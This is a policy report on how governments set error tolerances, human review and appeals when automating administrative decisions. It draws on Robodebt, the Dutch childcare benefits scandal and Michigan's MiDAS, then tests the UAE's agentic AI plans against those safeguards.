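# Error rates, human review and appeals in government plans to automate administration

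## Automated decisions and the three safeguards

Public authorities decide many individual cases, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a business owes, or whether a builder gets a permit. Software has done part of this work for decades. Governments and a number of think tanks have now published plans for it to do more, including with agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human input. In this report, a blueprint is any such plan, whether or not it has legal force.

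Some automated decisions will be wrong, as some official decisions always have been. The practical questions are how many wrong decisions an authority will accept, who reviews the software's output before it affects anyone, and what people can do about a bad result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the best-known failures of these safeguards, authorities demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it.

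### One claim, from application to payment

When a woman who works part time applies online for a benefit that depends on her income, software first checks that her form is complete, then that she meets the age and residence requirements. It compares the income she declared with tax records and may score her claim for the likelihood of fraud. If she has sent letters from an employer or a landlord, a language model may summarize them in a paragraph. An official or a program then approves or refuses the claim. If it is approved, the payment system calculates how much she receives.

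An automated decision is one about a person or business that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If an official decides, using a score, summary or recommendation from the software, it is an assisted decision. Software may do nearly all the work in both cases, and the difference is what the official contributes at the end.

Governments' rules differ in scope. Canada's federal directive covers both types, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which steps are in scope. Checking for blank fields and applying an age limit that the law states plainly are out of scope. Matching data for an officer, estimating the probability of fraud, summarising a file and recommending approval or denial are in scope, even where an officer makes the final decision.

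British data protection law has a narrower set of rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, before the decision applies, an official should review it, understand the system's limits, weigh the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome. An agency that checks one refusal in twenty is therefore still making automated decisions in the other nineteen. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

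Under the same draft, the ICO does not treat a program that applies a simple rule set in advance by a human as making a decision, so a refusal that follows mechanically from an income limit might fall outside the rules. Australian bodies use the term "automated decision making" more broadly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) includes programs that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation. The OAIC, Australia's information regulator, recommends in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that agencies disclose everything "from simple calculators to machine learning". The broader sense is more useful for benefits and tax, because a refusal affects the claimant in the same way whether it came from a formula or a model, and Robodebt used a formula.

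### Rules, scores and language models

Fixed rules written as code are the oldest technique. A programmer translates the law into instructions, and the same input always produces the same output. If the translation or the input is wrong, the program makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian legislation, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. But one correction to the code fixes all future cases.

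Bad records lead to wrong payments even when the formula is correct. Britain's State Pension depends on a person's record of National Insurance contributions, and a scheme that ran from 1978 to 2010 protected the entitlement of people who stayed at home to care for others. Officials failed to record some of those years. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' annual statistics, *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), errors of this type account for £6 in every £10 of pension underpayments that stem from contribution records.

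Rules also work badly where the law requires judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives the example of deciding whether a person "has made reasonable efforts". A programmer has to replace that with something countable, such as ten job applications a month, and a claimant who made only eight because she was in hospital would fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises Australian agencies not to automate discretion until they have taken independent legal advice.

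To produce a statistical risk score, software finds which features went with fraud or error in past cases and rates each new claim by how closely it matches them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes a commercial system in Nevada that scores cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit, so that caseworkers can start with those most likely to contain mistakes. Such a system misjudges some people even when it works as designed. Predictions always carry a margin of error, as the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) points out, and what is true of most of a group may not be true of every member. If the old files reflect prejudice, the scores can reproduce it. The agency also has to choose the score at which it acts, and a lower cut-off catches more bad claims but also flags more honest people.

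The mistakes language models make when generating text follow no such regular pattern. A summary may read well but omit a crucial fact. The best small test comes from British asylum cases, where interview transcripts can run past 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in 2024 in which specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of the decisions then showed similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but it is very weak evidence of what happens when faulty ones get through. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

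An agent adds steps to the process. It might find a claimant's tax record, write to them for a missing payslip, calculate the award and send the notice. If it starts with the record of someone with the same name, the result can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Small failure rates also add up, so if each of ten independent steps goes right 99% of the time, about one case in ten will contain a mistake.

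### What counts as an error

An error rate is the share of decisions, or of money paid, that is wrong when checked against the law and the facts. The two measures can differ widely because a claim that is wrong by a few pounds counts in full on the first and hardly at all on the second. Each year a specialist team at the DWP re-examines a sample of claims. In the year ending in 2026, it found that 24% of claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, were wrong. Overpayments came to 8.5% of spending on the benefit and underpayments to 0.4%.

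The type of error also matters. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, for example as owing a debt or committing fraud. A false negative is a case the system should have flagged but did not. Suppose 1,000 people claim the same amount, 50 of them are not entitled to it, and the agency refuses everyone the system flags.

| | Flagged and refused | Not flagged and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Not entitled (50 people) | 40 | 10 false negatives |
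| Entitled (950 people) | 50 false positives | 900 |

The agency has made 60 wrong decisions, an error rate of 6%. More than half of the 90 people it refused were entitled to the money. But an auditor who looks only at payments will find 10 bad ones among 910, or 1.1%. Without the system, the agency would have paid all 1,000 claims and got 50 wrong, which is 5% on either measure. So the system has cut the payment error rate by more than three quarters but increased the number of wrong decisions, and the new mistakes are all refusals of people who should have been paid.

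The headline error rate for American food assistance covers overpayments and underpayments, but officials measure wrongful denials separately. A finance expert told Blake that a state could therefore improve its figure while an eligible family goes without help.

### Why governments automate

Officials make mistakes without AI. The DWP uses the term "official error" for payments that are wrong because of a delay, a failure to act or a mistaken assessment by government staff or systems. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, puts official error at £1.1 billion overpaid and £1.2 billion underpaid in 2025-26. The DWP already uses a lot of software, so those figures don't isolate human judgement. Errors in Disability Living Allowance are a closer measure, since the award depends on an assessment of a person's needs. The DWP found that 7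 in 100 of those claims were underpaid, all because it had assessed the award incorrectly.

Software could prevent some official mistakes. The National Audit Office (NAO) has complained since 2018-19 that the DWP blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits when the department's own records show that income. The sum involved was £62 million in 2025-26, and the NAO thinks better use of the data could reduce it significantly.

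Backlogs are the more urgent motive. When the Home Office published its asylum pilots, appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average, according to EIN, an immigration law news service. The summary tool saved 23 minutes per case, about a third of the time spent reviewing transcripts, and a companion tool that searches policy documents saved 37. In the United States, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes states adopting AI to reduce caseloads, and a new federal law will make most states with high SNAP error rates pay part of the benefit bill. The third motive is consistency. Two officials may read the same file differently, and the ICO counts reducing that variability among the benefits of automation, though it is a benefit only if the consistent answer is right.

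### The safeguards and what each can catch

An error tolerance is the highest error rate an authority states in advance that it will accept, and the authority must act if the rate goes higher. Congress set a threshold of 6% for SNAP. A state at or above it must submit a plan for correcting its errors and, in most cases from October 2027, cover 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefit costs. The federal agriculture department announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The DWP aims to bring overpayments down to 2.8% by 2028-29, but this target is not an error tolerance because it carries no duty to act if the rate exceeds it.

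An error tolerance is meant to catch patterns. A rule that underpays every part-time worker by £3 a week will look unremarkable in any single file and shows up only when someone checks a sample and counts the errors. The same is true of a risk score that has gone out of date. A tolerance does not directly help a person who has received a refusal letter, and it cannot catch errors that the measure leaves out.

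Human review is an official's check of a system's output before the decision takes effect. The official can normally override the system, replacing its result with a different one. Review works well for errors that a careful reader can see in a single file, such as a summary that omits a payslip or a tax record that belongs to someone else. It works poorly when the official sees only a score without reasons. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly, also weakens review.

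Reviewers can also judge a system's output better if they know how often it is wrong. Michigan uses an AI tool to look for errors in SNAP cases before approval, and the state stresses that a human specialist remains responsible for each decision. In three months, the tool made 17,500 checks and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per check. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra scrutiny honest claimants faced.

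An appeal is a challenge by the affected person after the decision, heard inside the agency or by a tribunal or court. It can bring in facts that no system or reviewer had, such as that the woman left her second job in March. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for a human to reconsider it, and the reviewer should look at both the data the system used and any new evidence. The ICO distinguishes this "human intervention" from the "human involvement" that comes before a decision, so promising one does not provide the other.

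Appeals bring wrongful refusals to light but not false negatives, because hardly anyone contests a payment they should not have received. They also depend on the person knowing that a decision is wrong and having the time to fight it. Even so, they are an easy source of information, and the ICO advises organisations to treat frequent reversals as a possible sign of faults in the system. People can also challenge the system itself in court. South Africa's High Court held the automated vetting for a social grant unconstitutional, in a case brought by a think tank and a campaign group. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

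### A test for blueprints

By these definitions, a blueprint specifies an error tolerance if it gives a number or a procedure for setting one, so a commitment to "high accuracy" is not enough. It specifies review if it states who checks what, and with what power, which a bare promise of a "human in the loop" does not do. It specifies appeal if it names a route open to the affected person, rather than only stating that citizens' rights will be respected.

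The standard is deliberately low. A blueprint can meet it even if nobody has time to carry out the review it describes, and a blueprint that omits appeals may be covered by a general law that already provides them.

The asylum summary tool shows how the test works. It became operational in April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Alex Norris. The tool cannot decide a claim, and decision-makers must read all the evidence before they do. The answer therefore specifies human review, since it identifies who checks, what they check and their power over the result. Norris had also been asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate summaries away from caseworkers. He replied that the department was still setting out its evaluation and feedback arrangements for the tool. The answer fails on error tolerance because it gives neither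 an acceptable share of faulty summaries nor a procedure for setting one. It does not mention appeals either, although a refused asylum seeker can generally take the case to a tribunal under existing law.

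## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's fraud system

Inquiries and courts have shown where each safeguard failed in three schemes from the 2010s. In Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, software generated the debts and fraud accusations. The Dutch tax authority used software to choose which families to check, and officials then applied recovery rules that could cost a family a whole year's benefit because of a small gap in its paperwork.

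### How Robodebt produced a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. Employers reported the same pay to the tax office, but often only as a total for the year. Human Services had compared the two records for years and treated a discrepancy as a reason to check the file. Compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more exact pay details.

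Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and treated a difference between the income a recipient had reported and the income their employer had reported as evidence of an overpayment. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the recipient received a letter and had to go online to explain the difference. If the recipient gave no explanation, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then took the money from the person's current benefit or tax refund, or sent debt collectors. It could also add a 10% penalty.

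A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. A woman works for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
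|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned A$2,000 each, claimed nothing | Earned A$1,000 each, claimed nothing |
| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, correctly paid A$600 each | Earned A$1,000 each, entitled to A$200 each |
| Overpayment | None | 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 |

With the penalty she owes A$5,720, even though every figure she gave was true. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have matched her real pay. The method's accuracy depended on steady work, which many people on benefits do not have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, singles out students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

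Averaging could be accurate when pay was regular. Before Robodebt, officers used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular pay. Under Robodebt, the department used it by default for anyone who did not provide evidence of their actual earnings. That evidence was hard to find, because the letters covered jobs from as long as five years earlier, the department told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

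In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people sent letters did not respond, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

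The government hurried because of its savings target. It expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure, and planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. In its estimate, the government also counted each discrepancy as a probable debt, although officers had already reviewed the most promising files for those years and had probably recovered most of the money.

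### What officials knew

In 2014, before Robodebt began, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but it would have exceeded any sensible limit on errors. Nothing required the department to act on the result, and it went ahead with the scheme.

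A second warning concerned the law. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits legislation, told the department they doubted that averaging was consistent with an act that based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. Early in 2015 the department said that Parliament would have to change the law. Cabinet approved a proposal, submitted in March, that did not mention averaging and stated that officials would go on assessing income as before.

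When the press began to report false debts at the end of 2016, a public argument started over the scheme's error rate. Human Services said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate, which the department denied. Neither side counted the most serious mistakes. If a person received a letter, couldn't find her payslips and ended up with a false debt, the department counted her case as a success, among the 80%.

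Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, then brought back some staff involvement. From February 2017 an official had to take a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This was nominally human review, but the official still applied the same rule to the same annual figure. In the three financial years from 2017-18, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

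Staff who saw the problem had no power to override the method. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process did not collect enough information to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, and the Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

### Why the appeals changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside a debt because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate it from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal.

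The department followed such rulings as far as was convenient and kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not tell other tribunal members about the decisions or that it had accepted them. The tribunal did not publish first-instance rulings of this kind, so the next person to appeal had no way of knowing about them either. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another adverse ruling after an internal note pointed out that continuing would make the question of legality public.

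Appeals therefore corrected individual debts but did not change the rule. The judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 thought the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or had appealed them so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes him in *Learning from merits review*.

Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first held back the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers and officials cited his report for the next two years to defend the scheme. In March 2019, under pressure from Human Services, he removed a section on legality from a follow-up report.

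Court cases forced the government to end the scheme. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued in 2019, and in both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt five days after she filed. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The responsible minister did not learn of the opinion until late October, and on 19 November he announced that averaging alone would no longer be grounds for a debt. Eight days later, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, a Federal Court order in Amato's case declared her debt unlawful.

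### The cost of Robodebt and its aftermath

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives the most authoritative totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

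The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion by 2021-22, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Refunds and settlements have added to the cost, and The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

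The Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that Human Services officials had misled Cabinet and that both departments had worked to deceive the Ombudsman. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, which had done little to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them on regulating and auditing automated decisions. Others would require that senior officials see significant tribunal rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them. The Australian Government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all at least in principle.

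The Commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption authority. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. A general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the two to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime by either.

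Documents that came out through the Royal Commission also led to the reopening of the class action, which had settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The new evidence supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and would cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was unlawful and would cause harm. The parties reached a new settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum, including A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people have registered.

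People who lost money to a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without evidence. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum taken from them, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people whose deaths a debt helped to cause can also claim for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, so some claimants will have waited more than ten years since the debt.

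### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It pays the benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether families were entitled to it. From the early 2010s, after press reports of organised fraud, the authority pursued suspected abuse much harder.

Families came under suspicion in two ways. The first was a risk model that scored each application, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

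An official had to review each case the model selected, so on paper this was an assisted decision. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no information about why the score was high. The official could look for missing documents but could not judge whether the suspicion had any basis, and almost any family's file has something missing.

In the other route, which did not need a model, investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud treated all its customers as suspects and stopped their payments, often before looking at the individual cases. In one such case, which the National Ombudsman criticised in 2017, the authority had stopped the benefits of more than 200 families. A parliamentary committee heard that officials assumed 80% of the parents in these investigations were fraudulent and 20% were honest. That assumption, which nobody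 had checked, is the nearest thing to an error tolerance in the Dutch case, but it led officials to accept harm to one family in five, where a real tolerance would have made them stop.

The rule for recovering benefits did the most damage. Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €8,000 of it, and the parents can document €9,500 in payments. A proportionate rule would take back the benefit on the missing €500, which is €400. The Dutch tax authority held that a parent who could not prove the full cost, including her own share, was entitled to nothing, and demanded all €8,000 back. Families often faced such demands for several years at once. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable repayment plan.

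Parents could file an objection with the authority and then go to court. But the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted for years that the law left no room for a partial award, and lower courts generally followed it. The authority also left relevant documents out of some of the files it gave to judges. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State ruled that the authority had to take proportionality into account. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

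As in Australia, there was an early internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had treated the families in the childminding case unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only after the parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned in January 2021.

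Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and the state cancels many of their debts. Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Assessing their actual losses has been far slower than making the flat payment and is expected to continue until at least 2027. Palmen, who wrote the ignored memo, became the minister in charge of the operation at the end of 2024.

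### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency replaced laid-off staff with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $46 million. According to *Technology and Public Law*, a chapter of *Automation and the Administrative State*, the system treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically made a finding against the claimant. Between 2013 and 2015 it falsely accused more than 40,000 people. The agency seized their tax refunds and part of their wages and charged a penalty of 400% of the sum supposedly owed, plus interest. About 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy.

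MiDAS made part of the same error as Robodebt. A federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) how MiDAS spread a claimant's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so that someone who had worked for a month and then lost the job seemed to have earned money while claiming. Robodebt used this apparent income to raise a debt, while MiDAS used it to find fraud, which also requires intent, though it had no way to establish what a person had intended.

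The usual figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, is the share of fraud findings that turned out to be wrong in the agency's first review, of about 22,000 automated findings. It does not cover claims the system did not flag. Robert Charette's 2018 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reports a fuller review, in which 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system made alone were wrong. Even when staff had played some part, 44% of 22,589 findings were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not measure the effect of human review exactly.

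Claimants could appeal, but the deadline was short. MiDAS sent its questions and notices mostly to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended, and many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund. By then the deadline had often passed.

In a 2017 settlement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to stop using its fraud system's automated functions without human review and to refund some of the money it had collected. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in a class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people could claim damages from a state agency that had violated their constitutional rights. The state had collected more than $60 million through the system in four years, and it settled the case for $20 million in January 2023.

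### What the software caused

Of the three systems, only the Dutch risk model had learned from data, and it was used to choose whom to check, not to calculate how much to recover. Robodebt needed only division and subtraction, and Michigan's MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Yet reports often blame these failures on artificial intelligence. *Governing with AI* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues), for example, attributes the false accusations in Michigan to AI.

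Some of the harm did come from faulty software. Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also failed to match employers' names, so it counted the same earnings twice. Programmers could have fixed both faults, but averaging would still have given the woman in the example a false debt.

Australia ran the scheme by hand from July 2015, before the online system was ready. Staff raised debts from the same tax data, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply, so the mistake was already in the rule before the online system applied it. Software let the department apply the rule to 20,000 people a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. It also removed the conversation in which an officer might have learned that someone had worked for only half the year.

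The law played a different role in each case. Australian law was sound, but officials broke its requirement to use actual fortnightly income. Michigan law set the 400% penalty that made wrong findings ruinous. In the Netherlands, the highest court approved a harsh reading of the law, under which officials took back a family's entire benefit over a missing receipt. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would only have changed which families this happened to.

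## What national plans specify

Britain, Australia, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have all published plans to automate administration, but only the UAE has set a date and a percentage for automating its federal government. A plan can address each safeguard with a number, such as an error rate at which officials must stop a system, with a procedure, such as who checks which refusals and what they may change, or with a general principle, such as "human oversight". It can also omit the safeguard. Only a number or a procedure passes the test for blueprints.

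### The UAE's target of 50%

In April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also spoke of models that can carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Taken literally, this would mean automating government decisions on a large scale.

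It is hard to tell how much work the 50% target covers, because the government has described it in different units. The April announcement counted sectors, services and operations, and later official accounts refer to tasks or procedures. If each service counts once, reissuing a lost certificate counts as much as auditing a company's taxes. A ministry could then reach 50% by automating simple services and leave the difficult decisions to its staff. This would be the safer way to meet the target, but nothing in the announcement encourages ministries to choose it.

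The announcement gives ministers and officials an incentive to move fast. Over the two years the government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on how well they adopt the change, how quickly they implement the new standards and how well they use AI tools. Suppose a pilot wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty, and the minister delays the launch for three months to find out why. The delay would count against her on speed, and none of the published criteria would credit her for the wrongful refusals she prevented. In Robodebt the pressure came from a savings target, which also rewarded officials for going ahead.

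The announcement sets no error tolerance and does not provide for human review or appeals. Its closest provision is a promise to introduce the systems in phases, "based on continuous performance and impact assessment". This could become an error tolerance if the government specified how it will measure performance, who will do so and what result would halt the next phase. It has published none of these details so far.

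At the same meeting the Cabinet approved two policies on data. One makes digital records the official source of core data, and the other has agencies collect information once and share it, so people will no longer have to send the same document to several offices. But a wrong birth date or salary will also reach every service that draws on the record, much as gaps in British contribution records led to underpaid pensions. The records policy promises continuous data quality, though the announcement does not explain how a person can get an entry corrected.

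### The governance framework and the first agents

The Cabinet followed in May with a framework in which each ministry and federal body forms a team under its minister or head. The team must convert at least 50% of services and operations, set targets and choose indicators. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says the indicators are meant to evaluate the transformation, ensure efficiency and raise productivity. A team could add the share of wrong refusals, but it has no duty to. The government is also assessing the speed of the person who would choose that indicator.

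At the same meeting, the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in healthcare that would cover safety and quality standards, legal liability and patients' rights. The framework for the rest of the government includes nothing equivalent, although a wrongly cancelled residence permit can also do serious harm.

Later that month the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. They look less autonomous than the April speech suggested. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the procurement agent as supporting procurement teams and the customer service agent as giving staff faster access to information. These may therefore be assisted decisions, still made by an official.

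The tax auditing agent matters most for people outside government. It is meant to improve data verification and make audits faster and better. The government has not published how often the agent flags a correct return. If it examined 50,000 honest businesses and wrongly flagged 2% of them, 1,000 firms would have to find invoices and answer questions. Those firms would lose only some time if auditors checked the accounts before acting on a flag. If auditors treated the flag as proof, as Michigan did with discrepancies in its unemployment data, the firms would be charged money they did not owe.

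In June, the UAE government was starting 90-day sprints for 50 federal entities to build more AI agents. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reported that month that experts were warning that governance had to move from policy documents to operational controls.

### "Human leads, AI enables"

At an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials, Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister of cabinet affairs for strategic affairs, set out the principle "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The principle applies to the project's strategic track, which covers work such as policymaking, foresight and government performance. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) suggests that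 extending agents into executive decisions may well test it.

The phrase gives someone waiting on a benefit or a permit little information about whether a person will review their case. A minister who chooses which services to automate and a caseworker who reads each file before refusing it are both leading in some sense, but only the caseworker is carrying out human review. The officials at the workshop also discussed frameworks for classifying tasks, which could be more useful. If the government published a classification that barred AI agents from completing refusals and penalties alone, that would be a procedure.

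### The guide for designing services

The most detailed safeguards are in a guide that the National Committee for Agentic AI issued the same month to help federal bodies redesign their services. According to UAE Government (2026), an official web page, the guide is available only in Arabic and provides "human support when needed". Al Bayan's *"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026) carries a fuller summary by the state news agency WAM. This summary is still short, so the guide may settle points that it leaves open.

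Under the guide, a person describes what she needs in her own words. The assistant works out which service she means, gathers the data the government already holds and explains the steps. It must get her consent before it acts. It then carries out the request, sees it through and tells her what it has done and where she needs to step in. In exceptional cases or when the technology fails, it passes her to a specialist employee, along with the details of the request and the steps already completed, so she does not have to start again. When she receives the result, she can ask about it, correct it or object.

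Asking for consent first is a real safeguard and is easy to add. If the assistant has found the tax record of someone with the same name, the user may notice before it files anything. But she can check only her request, not how the authority will apply the law to it. Consent also doesn't help when the authority acts first. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS sent demands to people who had asked for nothing, and a tax audit also starts without a request.

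The handover to an employee has a similar limit. A system can often detect that a database is down or that a case fits no category, but it has much more trouble detecting its own confident mistakes. Robodebt's averaging produced a clean result every time, so a rule that brought in staff for exceptions and breakdowns would not have brought them in. A handover would count as human review if the guide required an employee to check certain results, such as every refusal, and gave her the power to change them. The summary mentions neither the required checks nor the power to change results.

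The right to object comes closest to passing the test on appeals, because it applies after the result, as an appeal should, and the affected person can use it herself. The summary does not identify who hears the objection, how long that person has to answer or whether the authority suspends a payment demand in the meantime. An objection handled by the same assistant would be worth much less than one handled by an official who was not involved.

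The guide also changes what counts as success. Mohammed bin Taliah, who leads the project's work on government services, said the government would judge an assistant by whether it completes the service and gets the person what they want. This is a sensible measure for licence renewals but a poor one for benefits with conditions, because it would count a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it as a success and a correct refusal as a failure.

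### A 90% improvement in accuracy

The UAE did not publish a figure on accuracy until November, when the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which are to keep to the 50% goal, train 80,000 employees, cut the time operations take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's outputs by 90%.

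The published target gives no baseline and is ambiguous. The more natural reading is 90% fewer errors, so an error rate of 10% would fall to 1% and a rate of 2% to 0.2%. A 90% increase in the share of correct decisions would be possible only for an authority that now gets fewer than about 53% of them right; a share of 80% would have to rise to 152%. The government would need to know its present error rate to tell whether it had succeeded, and it has not published one with the target. The government may also mean a broader quality score, of which accuracy is only one part.

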